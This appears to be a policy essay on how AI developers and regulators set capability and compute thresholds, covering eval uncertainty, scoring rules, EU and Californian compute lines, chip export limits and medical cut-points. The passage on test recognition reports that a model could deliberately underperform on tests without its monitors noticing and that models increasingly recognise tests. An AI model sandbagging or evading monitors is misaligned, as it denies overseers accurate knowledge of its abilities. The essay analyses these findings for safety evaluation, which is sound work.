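Judgement played a larger part in Astra's cyber classification, for which OpenAI published results but no pass marks. A model can qualify as Critical by breaking into "many" hardened systems unaided. OpenAI's security staff gave Astra two such targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the staff found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also needed no more than 12 hours to find a way to take control of the operating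 system.

Two targets may not count as "many". Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader of the definition could have left the model at High. The scores alone therefore didn't determine the classification, though OpenAI's more cautious reading seems reasonable because the successes covered several kinds of system.

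### Acting when a level cannot be ruled out

Developers have often applied safeguards before they were sure that a model had reached a dangerous capability level. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in May 2025, the company could keep a model's existing safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

This lowers the effective cut-point, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a dangerous level corresponds to a true score of *T* on some test, and the measured score has a standard error of σ. If a developer applies safeguards unless it is 95 percent sure that the model is below the level, the safeguards start at a measured score of

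T − 1.645σ

The table takes a level at 60 points and compares this rule with two others.

| Rule for applying safeguards | Starts at, if σ = 8 | Starts at, if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unless 95% sure the model is below the level | 47 | 53 |
| If the model is more likely than not above it | 60 | 60 |
| Only if 95% sure the model is above it | 73 | 67 |

A model that scores 50 on the less precise test gets safeguards under the first rule but not under the others. The same calculation gives the chance of putting a model in the wrong class when its compute estimate is uncertain. The cautious rule gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because a more precise test moves the effective cut-point closer to 60 and exempts more models that are really below 60.

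Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it activated its third set of safeguards, ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that ASLs, or AI Safety Levels, were packages of safeguards that the policy originally tied to capability levels. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, each with a margin of 13 points.

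The second group did 2.53 times as well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was below both thresholds, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the lower one to rule out the dangerous level. Claude Sonnet 4, at 1.7 times, kept the earlier safeguards. The caution about Opus 4 was justified because the groups were so small. At the extremes of the two margins of error, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds.

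OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did the same with GPT-5 a month later. According to a passage recorded by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company web pages, OpenAI did so without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It first classified a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

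OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level 25 days after announcing that it couldn't rule this out. In those 25 days, the company isolated its test environments, restricted access to the model and monitored the model's reasoning during training. OpenAI reported that a large training run it had paused after an earlier security incident resumed only on 28 August. If the company had waited for confirmation before introducing these controls, some of the riskiest development work could have gone ahead without them.

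But developers don't always apply the rule when they are uncertain. In December 2025, OpenAI classed GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity while predicting that its models would cross that threshold "in the near future". In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an important level in automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. In response, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, one of the higher level's requirements. In September, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

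These decisions could all be right. A developer can be uncertain and still think the chance of danger is small enough to accept, but none of the companies has published how small that chance must be. If the limit is 5 percent, safeguards start well below the dangerous level, and if it is 40 percent, they start just short of it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's safety tests, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that it deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident" that it didn't. Whether that much uncertainty should have led to a Critical rating depends on the limit, which OpenAI has not published.

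### Small tests and clustered tests

Some of the error in a test score comes from chance, because a test contains only a sample of the tasks a model might face, and a different sample would give a different score. When a test has fewer tasks, a wider range of true abilities could explain the result.

| Test | Result | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, Astra | 86 of 226 | 32% to 45% |
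| The same test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 226 | 11% to 20% |
| Breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra | 10 of 22 | 27% to 65% |
| Long cyber operations, Astra | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| The same test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The intervals come from the standard formula for a proportion. Irregular's large test clearly separates Astra from Sol, but the ten-task test doesn't. With a pass mark of 70 percent on the ten-task test, Astra would pass and Sol would fail, although chance could easily explain either result.

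Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a biology test built from 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Using unpublished results is sensible because the model can't have trained on the answers. But if a model got 14 of the 21 yes-or-no items right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 45 to 83 percent. That range includes the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the model might only be guessing. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory, which is appropriate for a test with so few items.

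A test can also measure less than its number of items suggests. SRE-Bench, in which a model works out what a program does without seeing its source code, has 262 items, but they all come from 19 programs. A model that understands one version of a program will probably understand the others, so the uncertainty in its score is larger than a formula that treats the 262 items as independent would give.

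METR publishes intervals for the time horizon, a well-known measure of AI ability. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR had few tasks long enough to find the point at which the model would start to fail regularly.

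### Effort, saturation and leaked answers

Chance errors can push a score either way, but testers who don't try hard enough to draw out an ability get a score that is too low. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. To draw out Astra's ability in its browser test, OpenAI let the model work for more than a day at its highest reasoning setting, with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

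Refusals can also hide an ability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, scored GPT-6 Astra only on the questions it answered. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 39 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 65 percent under this rule but 39 percent if refusals count as failures. The first figure is the better guide to what the model knows, although it can be too high if the refused questions were harder than the rest. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a task about evading the checks on DNA orders, but an updated variant refused every time. A tester who counted refusals as failures could have concluded that the update had reduced the model's knowledge.

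A test stops measuring progress once models reach its maximum score. OpenAI retired the tests it had used for the High cyber level because its models had nearly mastered them. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, Astra scored 100 percent even at its lowest reasoning setting. A perfect score can show that a model has passed a lower capability level, but not how close the model is to the next one.

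ExploitBench also shows how a score can overstate a model's ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, published flaw and broke in through that. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the result, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The noze article reports scores of 39.0 percent for Astra and 11.5 percent for Sol on the newer version. But OpenAI describes results on the newer flaws in terms of full control of the target, while ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, so recall may explain only part of Astra's fall from 100 to 39 percent.

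The protein test had a different leak. The model saw five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to the target, but it wasn't supposed to know how many would. Some versions worked it out from a setting in the test's software whose name contained "single_true". A model that knows there is one correct answer can pick at random and be right 20 percent of the time, two thirds of the way to the 30 percent pass mark, without any knowledge of biology. Astra's score of zero is therefore odd, and suggests that the model was usually naming several proteins or none. The score is weak evidence of how well Astra understands binding.

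Models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, at least when researchers told it to. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. These results contain no evidence that either company's model hid a dangerous ability without being told to. If one did, repeating the test with more items would not help, because those items would be affected in the same way.

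### How the scoring rule can change the class

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as language models grew. Small models scored close to zero on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, while larger ones did well. This was worrying for anyone setting safety levels, because they would have no time to prepare for an ability that appeared without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring rules had produced many of the apparently sudden jumps in ability as models grew. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit, for example, usually got no credit. When they gave partial credit to the same models' answers, performance rose smoothly with size. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparently sudden abilities occurred under just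 two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

SRE-Bench counts a task as solved only if the model meets all of the task's six objectives. If a model meets each objective with probability *q*, independently of the others, it solves a share *q*⁶ of the tasks on average.

| Share of objectives met | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 98% | 89% |

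As the share of objectives met (left-hand column) rises from 70 to 98 percent, an increase of less than half, the share of tasks solved (right-hand column) rises more than sevenfold. On the first attempt, Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks and Astra 88.0 percent. Under the formula, those scores would correspond to meeting about 91 and 98 percent of the objectives. Only Astra would pass if the pass mark were 60 percent of tasks, but both would pass if it were 90 percent of objectives. The true gap in objectives is probably wider than the formula gives, because a model that can figure out how a program works is likely to meet several objectives at once.

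The number of attempts allowed also affects whether a model passes. Within four attempts, Sol solved 68.7 percent of the tasks, so it too would clear a pass mark of 60 percent. If each attempt had an independent 55.9 percent chance of success, Sol would have solved 96 percent. The actual figure is much lower because Sol repeatedly failed the same hard tasks.

METR's time horizons show the same effect without an invented pass mark. Anthropic's 2024 policy used "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" as a benchmark for models that can work on their own. METR publishes the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50 percent and 80 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, these were 4 hours 49 minutes, which is inside Anthropic's range, and 27 minutes, which is far below it. The choice of success rate can also change how models rank. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter horizon than Opus 4.5 at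 50 percent, about 2 hours 42 minutes, but a longer one at 80 percent, 32 minutes.

All-or-nothing scoring is still valid, because an attack that fails at the last step doesn't break into anything. For an attacker, the jump from 12 to 89 percent is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring comes closer to measuring present danger, but partial credit gives better warning that a model is approaching a level, because it shows improvement while the number of complete successes is still near zero. A developer that acts when it can't rule out a level therefore needs partial credit more than one that waits for proof that the model has reached it.

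### Judgement or fixed numbers

Developers have a good case for not deciding by test score alone. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would have counted as genuine under any fixed pass mark, although people reading its attempts could see that it had sometimes relied on memory. A fixed mark on the protein test would still have applied after the leak. Tests also become outdated within a year or so, and a company bound to an old one would be measuring the wrong thing. Anthropic faced this problem in 2024, when it replaced a set of placeholder tasks with tests it considered stronger, then found that its own policy might have required a formal amendment first. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

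Critics reply that outsiders can't check a judgement the way they can check a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest update, welcomes several changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The people who make the judgement also work for a company that wants to release the model.

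The critics seem right that the present arrangements leave too much open, but a fixed number isn't the only remedy. Before testing, a developer could publish its pass marks and the chance of error it is willing to accept, then explain any departure from them. OpenAI's biology tests come fairly close to this, because they give a number, a reason for it and a result. Its cyber classification doesn't, because it relies on the word "many", which readers could interpret differently. Outside review would help too. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

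Developers also change their tests often, which makes models hard to compare even if the pass marks stay fixed. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench, which raised scores slightly, and replaced several other tests. It had a sensible reason for each change, but when both the model and the test have changed, a reader can't tell how much of a move from High to Critical comes from the model. Running the old model on the new test largely solves this, and OpenAI did so with Sol on most of its cyber tests.

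In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, the company suggested judging when a model reaches a threshold by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, but did not say where the threshold should be. Perplexity varies continuously and doesn't reach a ceiling the way an exam score does, and developers could use it to compare models if they all used the same text. But perplexity, like training compute, indicates only general ability. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in how much they know about viruses.

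## What happens when people know on which side of the line a model will fall?

If AI developers know which side of a threshold a planned model will fall on, they can change the model to keep it below the threshold or lobby the people who set it. Under the companies' own safety frameworks, developers set the thresholds themselves.

### Breaks and boundaries drawn to suit someone

Monmonier (2005), in *Lying with Maps*, made American birth rates look too low by putting nearly three quarters of the states in the lowest class, and too high by painting much of the country black. He had earlier written a program that searched for class breaks that would make one map resemble another. He tried it on population growth and net migration in the 1960s, which had a correlation of 0.93, and the two maps looked much alike. When he reversed the goal, the program found breaks that made the same two variables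 look unrelated. On that migration map, three of the five classes contained only one state each, and another held most of the states. Monmonier advises readers to be suspicious of any map with one huge class and several tiny ones, although he thinks careless use of software misleads people more often than deceit does.

Gerrymandering changes the units and leaves the cut-point at half the votes. A party redraws the districts to pack its opponents into a few or split them among many. How much this can achieve depends on where people live. Fowler's *Race, space, and the geography of representation* describes tens of thousands of random plans for Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts. People over 65 made up 15.4 percent of the state, and in most plans the average district was within 2 points of that. Black residents made up 11.9 percent but lived mostly in a few places, and the average district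 differed from the state figure by 12 to 14 points. The most extreme district was often more than 40 points above it.

No independent body like Britain's Boundary Commissions sets AI thresholds. The commissions keep constituencies under review because of the risk of gerrymandering, according to Geographical Referencing Learning Resources, a teaching site. They follow rules that Parliament fixed in advance. Apart from five island seats, every constituency's electorate must be within 5 percent of the average, and since 2020 Parliament has had no power to reject the commissions' map.

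### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in eight days

Negotiators took up compute late in the talks on the EU's AI Act. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, they debated figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest figure had appeared in a research paper that July as an example of how a simple rule might look.

Two drafts show how the figure changed. Spain, then chairing the Council of the European Union, circulated the first on 28 November 2023 as an annex to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The second is the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from 6 December.

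| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What counts | "Amount of compute" | "Cumulative amount of compute" |
| Separate presumption based on reach | 10,000 business users in the EU | None |
| Who has to evaluate models | Developers of all general-purpose models | Only developers of systemic-risk models |
| How the Commission can change the figure | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

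The negotiators lowered the cut-point tenfold, and the word "cumulative" widened what counts toward it. They also stopped requiring developers to evaluate models below the line, which made the line matter more. The last row affects who can move the line later. According to Spain's note, implementing acts give member states more say, so the change to delegated acts reduced their control over the cut-point.

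Neither draft shows who asked for 10²⁵, but the parties' general positions are clearer. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, reported that the European Parliament wanted binding requirements, while France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation". The French developer Mistral AI complained about the compliance burden, but an alliance of small and medium-sized digital firms wanted rules for the large models. Agence Europe later reported that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. A lower figure is consistent with that account but doesn't prove that the Parliament proposed it.

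All sides could work out who would be covered. In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules, counted the models above each candidate threshold.

| Threshold | Models above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0 | None |
| 10²⁵ | 2 | OpenAI and, tentatively, Inflection |
| 10²⁴ | 10 | Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI |

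No European company appears in any row, so the threshold mattered to Mistral because of models it had not yet trained. The Future Society recommended strict duties starting at 10²⁴. The law professor Hacker (2023) also called 10²⁵ too high in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*. He argued that a threshold of 10²⁴ would cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already posed systemic risks.

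Stanford CRFM proposed leaving the threshold's value out of the law and having an AI Office set it later, using evidence of a model's impact, such as its number of customers. This would have made it harder for developers to aim for one side of the line, but also harder for them to know in advance which duties to prepare for.

### Pressure to raise the European line

Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. Six months later, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties began in August 2025, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July 2025, France and Germany were pushing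 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

A self-interested request to revise the threshold can still be right. Bertuzzi reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models at a given time, and 10²⁵ no longer does that. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

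That recommendation gives a way to check how far the line should move. In mid-2025, Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 models, 16 of which were above 2 × 10²⁵. Another eight models were known to be above 10²⁵ but had no numerical estimate, so a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ would have covered between 16 and 24 models. On Epoch AI's estimate, Mistral Large 2 would have been just above that threshold. A proposal for 3 × 10²⁵ would exclude it, and would need a justification other than the number of models.

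Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. The threshold is still 10²⁵.

### California's second cut-point

In California, the argument was mostly about which criteria to use alongside the compute threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models that could be expected to perform similarly. Start-ups and investors feared that the bill would cover them. Wiener's later amendments removed the clause on similar performance and added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

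No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Heim and Koessler wrote in May 2024, so legislators could still adjust the definition without exempting any existing model. But the $100 million cost condition raised the effective threshold. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that sum bought 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and it would buy 2.9 × 10²⁶ if prices halved. The effective threshold would therefore have risen without another vote as computing got cheaper.

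Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection was to using size and cost as the measure, not to where the bill set the cut-point. The law he signed a year later kept the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and dropped the cost condition. Its revenue test protects start-ups while the compute threshold stays fixed.

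### How economists detect bunching

When crossing a line is costly, some of those who would have landed just above it stop just below. Economists call the resulting pile-up bunching. To measure it, they count cases at each value, fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the line, and use the curve to estimate how many cases would be near the line if it didn't exist:

excess share = (observed count − expected count) / expected count

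Suppose the curve predicts 400 firms with 45 to 49 employees and 350 with 50 to 54, but the actual counts are 480 and 270. There are 80 more firms than predicted just below the line, an excess of 20 percent, and 80 fewer just above it. The matching shortfall is useful evidence because an excess alone could have another cause.

French labour law is a well-known example, since many of its rules begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In its model, better managers run larger firms, but some whose firms would have grown slightly past 50 employees keep them at 49. The distortion in firm sizes can therefore be used to work out how much the rules cost.

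They estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP in their main case, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These figures depend on their economic model much more than the bulge does. Employers may also misreport their headcount, which would produce the same bulge without changing firm size.

### Chips built to fit American export limits

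In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so officials had evidently drawn the limits with that chip in mind.

Within weeks, NVIDIA was legally and openly offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023, the government dropped the data-speed test and relied on processing power, both in total and relative to the chip's area. NVIDIA then designed new chips for China. The H20 scored 2,368, below a new limit that began at 2,400, and the L2 scored 1,544, below another that began at 1,600.

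Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable AI work, she would control the new chip the next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory speed or data-exchange speed, neither of which was part of the 2023 limits. The H20 had faster memory than the far more powerful H100, which made it useful for running models. That July, the government reversed course and said it would grant licences.

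Officials changed the measure twice in under three years because designers could keep one quantity within a fixed cut-point while improving another. The evidence of bunching near the limits is also unusually good, since chip specifications are public and exact. Both the H20 and the L2 fell within 4 percent of a limit.

### Do AI models bunch below the compute thresholds?

Developers have much less incentive to keep a model below a training threshold than chipmakers have to keep a chip below an export threshold. NVIDIA expected to lose $5.5 billion on H20 stock and commitments when the licence requirement began. The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €1 million for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, or 0.42 percent of the €234 million needed to develop it. The estimate was based on the European Parliament's version of the rules, not the final one, and left out the cost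 of delay and the risk of fines. Even if compliance cost several times as much, it would still be a small share of the cost of the model.

A developer would therefore probably give up only a little capability to avoid the duties. By Ho and colleagues' formula, cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁵ lowers a model's capability score by 0.008 points, which hardly anyone would notice. Cutting it from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ lowers the score by 0.18 points, about a third of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Any bunching below the line should come mostly from models that would have landed slightly above it.

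DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with bunching, but one model isn't enough to show a pattern. GPT-5 is no better as evidence of bunching below the 10²⁶ threshold, because Epoch AI has another explanation for its modest training run.

Bunching is hard to test for properly because there are so few models. Suppose a smooth curve predicts five models in a narrow band below the threshold. If bunching raised the count by 20 percent, there would be six, but six or more would appear by chance 38 percent of the time. Ten models would be fairly convincing evidence, since that many would appear by chance only 3 percent of the time, but bunching would have to double the count. A researcher would need a band with an expected count of about 70 models to have a 50 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent excess.

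Errors in the estimates would also hide a real cluster of models just below the line. If a model's true compute is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and outsiders can estimate it to within a factor of two, their estimate has a 45 percent chance of being above 10²⁵, so nearly half of such a cluster would appear to be over the line. Erben and colleagues note that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek has shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

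The expected count is also hard to work out, because training runs grow so fast that the curve for one year doesn't fit the next, whereas the French firms' sizes changed slowly. A researcher could compare models from before and after December 2023, or developers who sell in the EU with those who don't.

The Commission is better placed than outsiders to test for bunching just below the threshold, but it can't do so from notifications alone, because developers notify it only about models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would need to use its power to request technical documentation, which includes training compute, for models from perhaps a third of the threshold upwards. It would also need records, made before training began, of how much compute developers planned to use, to distinguish those who limited training to stay below the threshold from those who never planned to exceed it.

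### Developers who revise their own capability levels

Capability levels are easier to change than legal thresholds, because the company that trains the model also defines them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied stricter safeguards to a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and preparation but does not automatically trigger the safeguards. Anthropic described the new policy as more flexible and informed by a year of experience.

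OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks. It had recently rated models Medium for persuasion, one level below High, and the old framework barred the release of any model that stayed at High after safeguards. OpenAI said the framework should focus on severe, measurable harms, and that usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, would address persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's list of changes omitted its reduced commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

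A company can also keep a capability level where it is and weaken the safeguards that level requires. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its third set of safeguards, so that the safeguards no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 with that set. Anthropic disclosed the change in its list of revisions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised the company for weakening a requirement just before it had to meet it.

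The timing is suspicious, but it also has an innocent explanation. Developers learn what is wrong with a definition mainly by testing models that come close to it, so honest corrections would also cluster near the line. And developers don't always choose the reading that suits them. OpenAI, for example, classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart more easily if a developer that changed the definition of a capability level also reported how its current models would be classed under the old wording. The revision would matter little for now if no model's class changed. But if the new wording alone exempted a model from safeguards, the developer would have to defend that exemption as well as the definition.

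## How should a cut-point be chosen when a decision depends on it?

A company that revises a capability level, or a legislature that moves a compute threshold, should be able to explain why the new cut-point is better than the old one. Doctors have to do this when they change the blood pressure that counts as hypertension, and so do nuclear regulators when they limit the risk of an accident. Their experience shows what someone needs to know to choose a cut-point well, and much of that knowledge is still missing for AI.

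### What splitting a measurement costs

Medical researchers often dichotomise a measurement before they analyse it, which means splitting it into two groups, such as "high" and "low" cholesterol. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculated the resulting loss for two related variables that follow a normal distribution. If a researcher splits one variable at its mean, the split variable explains only about 64 percent as much of the variation in the other. In a typical study, this is like discarding 38 percent of the cases, and splitting both variables is like discarding 60 percent.

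The loss grows as the cut-point moves away from the middle:

share of information kept = h² / (q × (1 − q))

Here *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-point and *q* is the share of cases above it. At the median, *h* is 0.399 and *q* is 0.5, which gives 0.64. With only the top 10 percent of cases above the cut-point, the result is 0.34. Compute thresholds are usually closer to the second case because they are meant to single out the largest models. If the logarithm of compute were normally distributed, a regulator who recorded only which models were in the top tenth would lose about two thirds of the information in the exact figures about how compute relates to danger.

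Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, describe a model for predicting the course of a liver disease. The model explained 31 percent more of the variation when it used patients' exact bilirubin levels than when it split them at the median. Using four or five groups instead of two can make the loss quite small. Muller similarly found that maps had gained most of their accuracy by the time they had five classes.

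Researchers still split measurements into two categories despite these warnings. The statistician Erik van Zwet (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study of 21,435 clinical trials, 66 percent of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Some of these outcomes, such as death, are naturally yes-or-no, but many came from splitting a measurement.

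Doctors often defend reducing measurements to two categories by saying that they have to decide whether to treat a patient. A reader of van Zwet's post replied that a track coach also has to decide who makes the team, but doesn't use a stopwatch that shows only "fast" and "slow". This seems right, and it applies to AI. A duty can begin at a cut-point while developers still report exact compute and test scores, which the regulator can later use to check whether the cut-point is in the right place.

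Another reader gave the example of blood tests for pancreatitis. A result above 300 units counts as positive, and people who test positive are, as a group, much more likely to have the disease. But a result of 301 is hardly any evidence of disease, while a result of 3,000 is strong evidence. Similarly, "above 10²⁵ FLOP" describes both Pangu Ultra and Grok 4, although Grok 4 used about 45 times as much compute.

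### Cut-points picked to fit the data

Researchers sometimes try several cut-points and keep the one that best separates the patients who did well from those who did badly. Altman and colleagues warned against these "optimal" cut-points in 1994, and Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei repeated the warning in 2006. Altman and Royston explain that this method often leads researchers to find a relationship where there is none, and exaggerates real differences between the groups.

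A threshold chosen after seeing the results can appear to work by chance. Suppose two of four models are dangerous, and compute has nothing to do with which two. If the models are ranked by compute, the dangerous pair can fall in six equally likely positions. A regulator who decides beforehand to flag the top two models makes at most one mistake in only one of the six cases. A regulator who picks the best threshold after seeing the results makes at most one mistake in four of the six, but that threshold would do no better than chance on the next four models.

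Natural breaks depend only on the measurements, not the outcomes, so they avoid this bias but can't show where danger begins.

### The lower line for high blood pressure

In November 2017, two American medical bodies lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. The first number in each pair is systolic pressure, the pressure when the heart beats. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline* reports how this changed the classification of American adults, based on measurements from 2011 to 2014.

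| | Older guideline (2003) | 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with hypertension | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| Adults advised to take medication | 34.3% | 36.2% |
| Adults on medication whose pressure was above the goal | 39.0% | 53.4% |

Lowering the cut-point for hypertension caused nearly 14 percent of adults to be newly classed as hypertensive, although their blood pressure had not changed. The size of the effect varied by place. According to *Changes in the prevalence of measures associated with hypertension among Iranian adults*, the share of adults with hypertension rose 1.4-fold in the United States, 1.6-fold in Korea and 1.9-fold in Southwest China. In one study in Tehran, it rose from 12.6 to 42.7 percent. As with compute thresholds, the effect of moving a cut-point depends on how many cases lie between the old cut-point and the new one.

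The share of Americans advised to take medication rose by only 1.9 percentage points, because the guideline used a second criterion for treatment. It recommended drugs for people between the old and new lines only if they had heart disease or a high risk of it, and advised most of the others to change their diet and exercise. (The older guideline already recommended drugs for some people below its own line, such as those with diabetes, which is why more people qualified for medication than had hypertension.)

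The guideline's writers had evidence from trials such as SPRINT, an American trial of 9,361 people at high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. The trial ended ahead of schedule in 2015, after the below-120 group had about a quarter fewer major cardiovascular events. A 2017 analysis that pooled many trials found the lowest risks in groups whose average systolic pressure had fallen to between 120 and 124. These results support treating high-risk patients more intensively, but they are weaker evidence for calling a healthy 30-year-old with a pressure of 132 hypertensive, because the people in SPRINT were at much higher risk.

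Lowering blood pressure can also cause harm. Bress, Colantonio and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Potential Cardiovascular Disease Events Prevented* that meeting the 2017 goals would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than meeting the older goals. But compared with current blood pressure levels, it could cause nearly 3.3 million more serious adverse events over ten years. Deciding whether this trade-off is worthwhile requires judging how bad a stroke is compared with, say, a fainting fit that puts a patient in hospital.

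### Why risk matrices can mislead

Safety managers often use a risk matrix, a grid that classifies hazards by probability and severity. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

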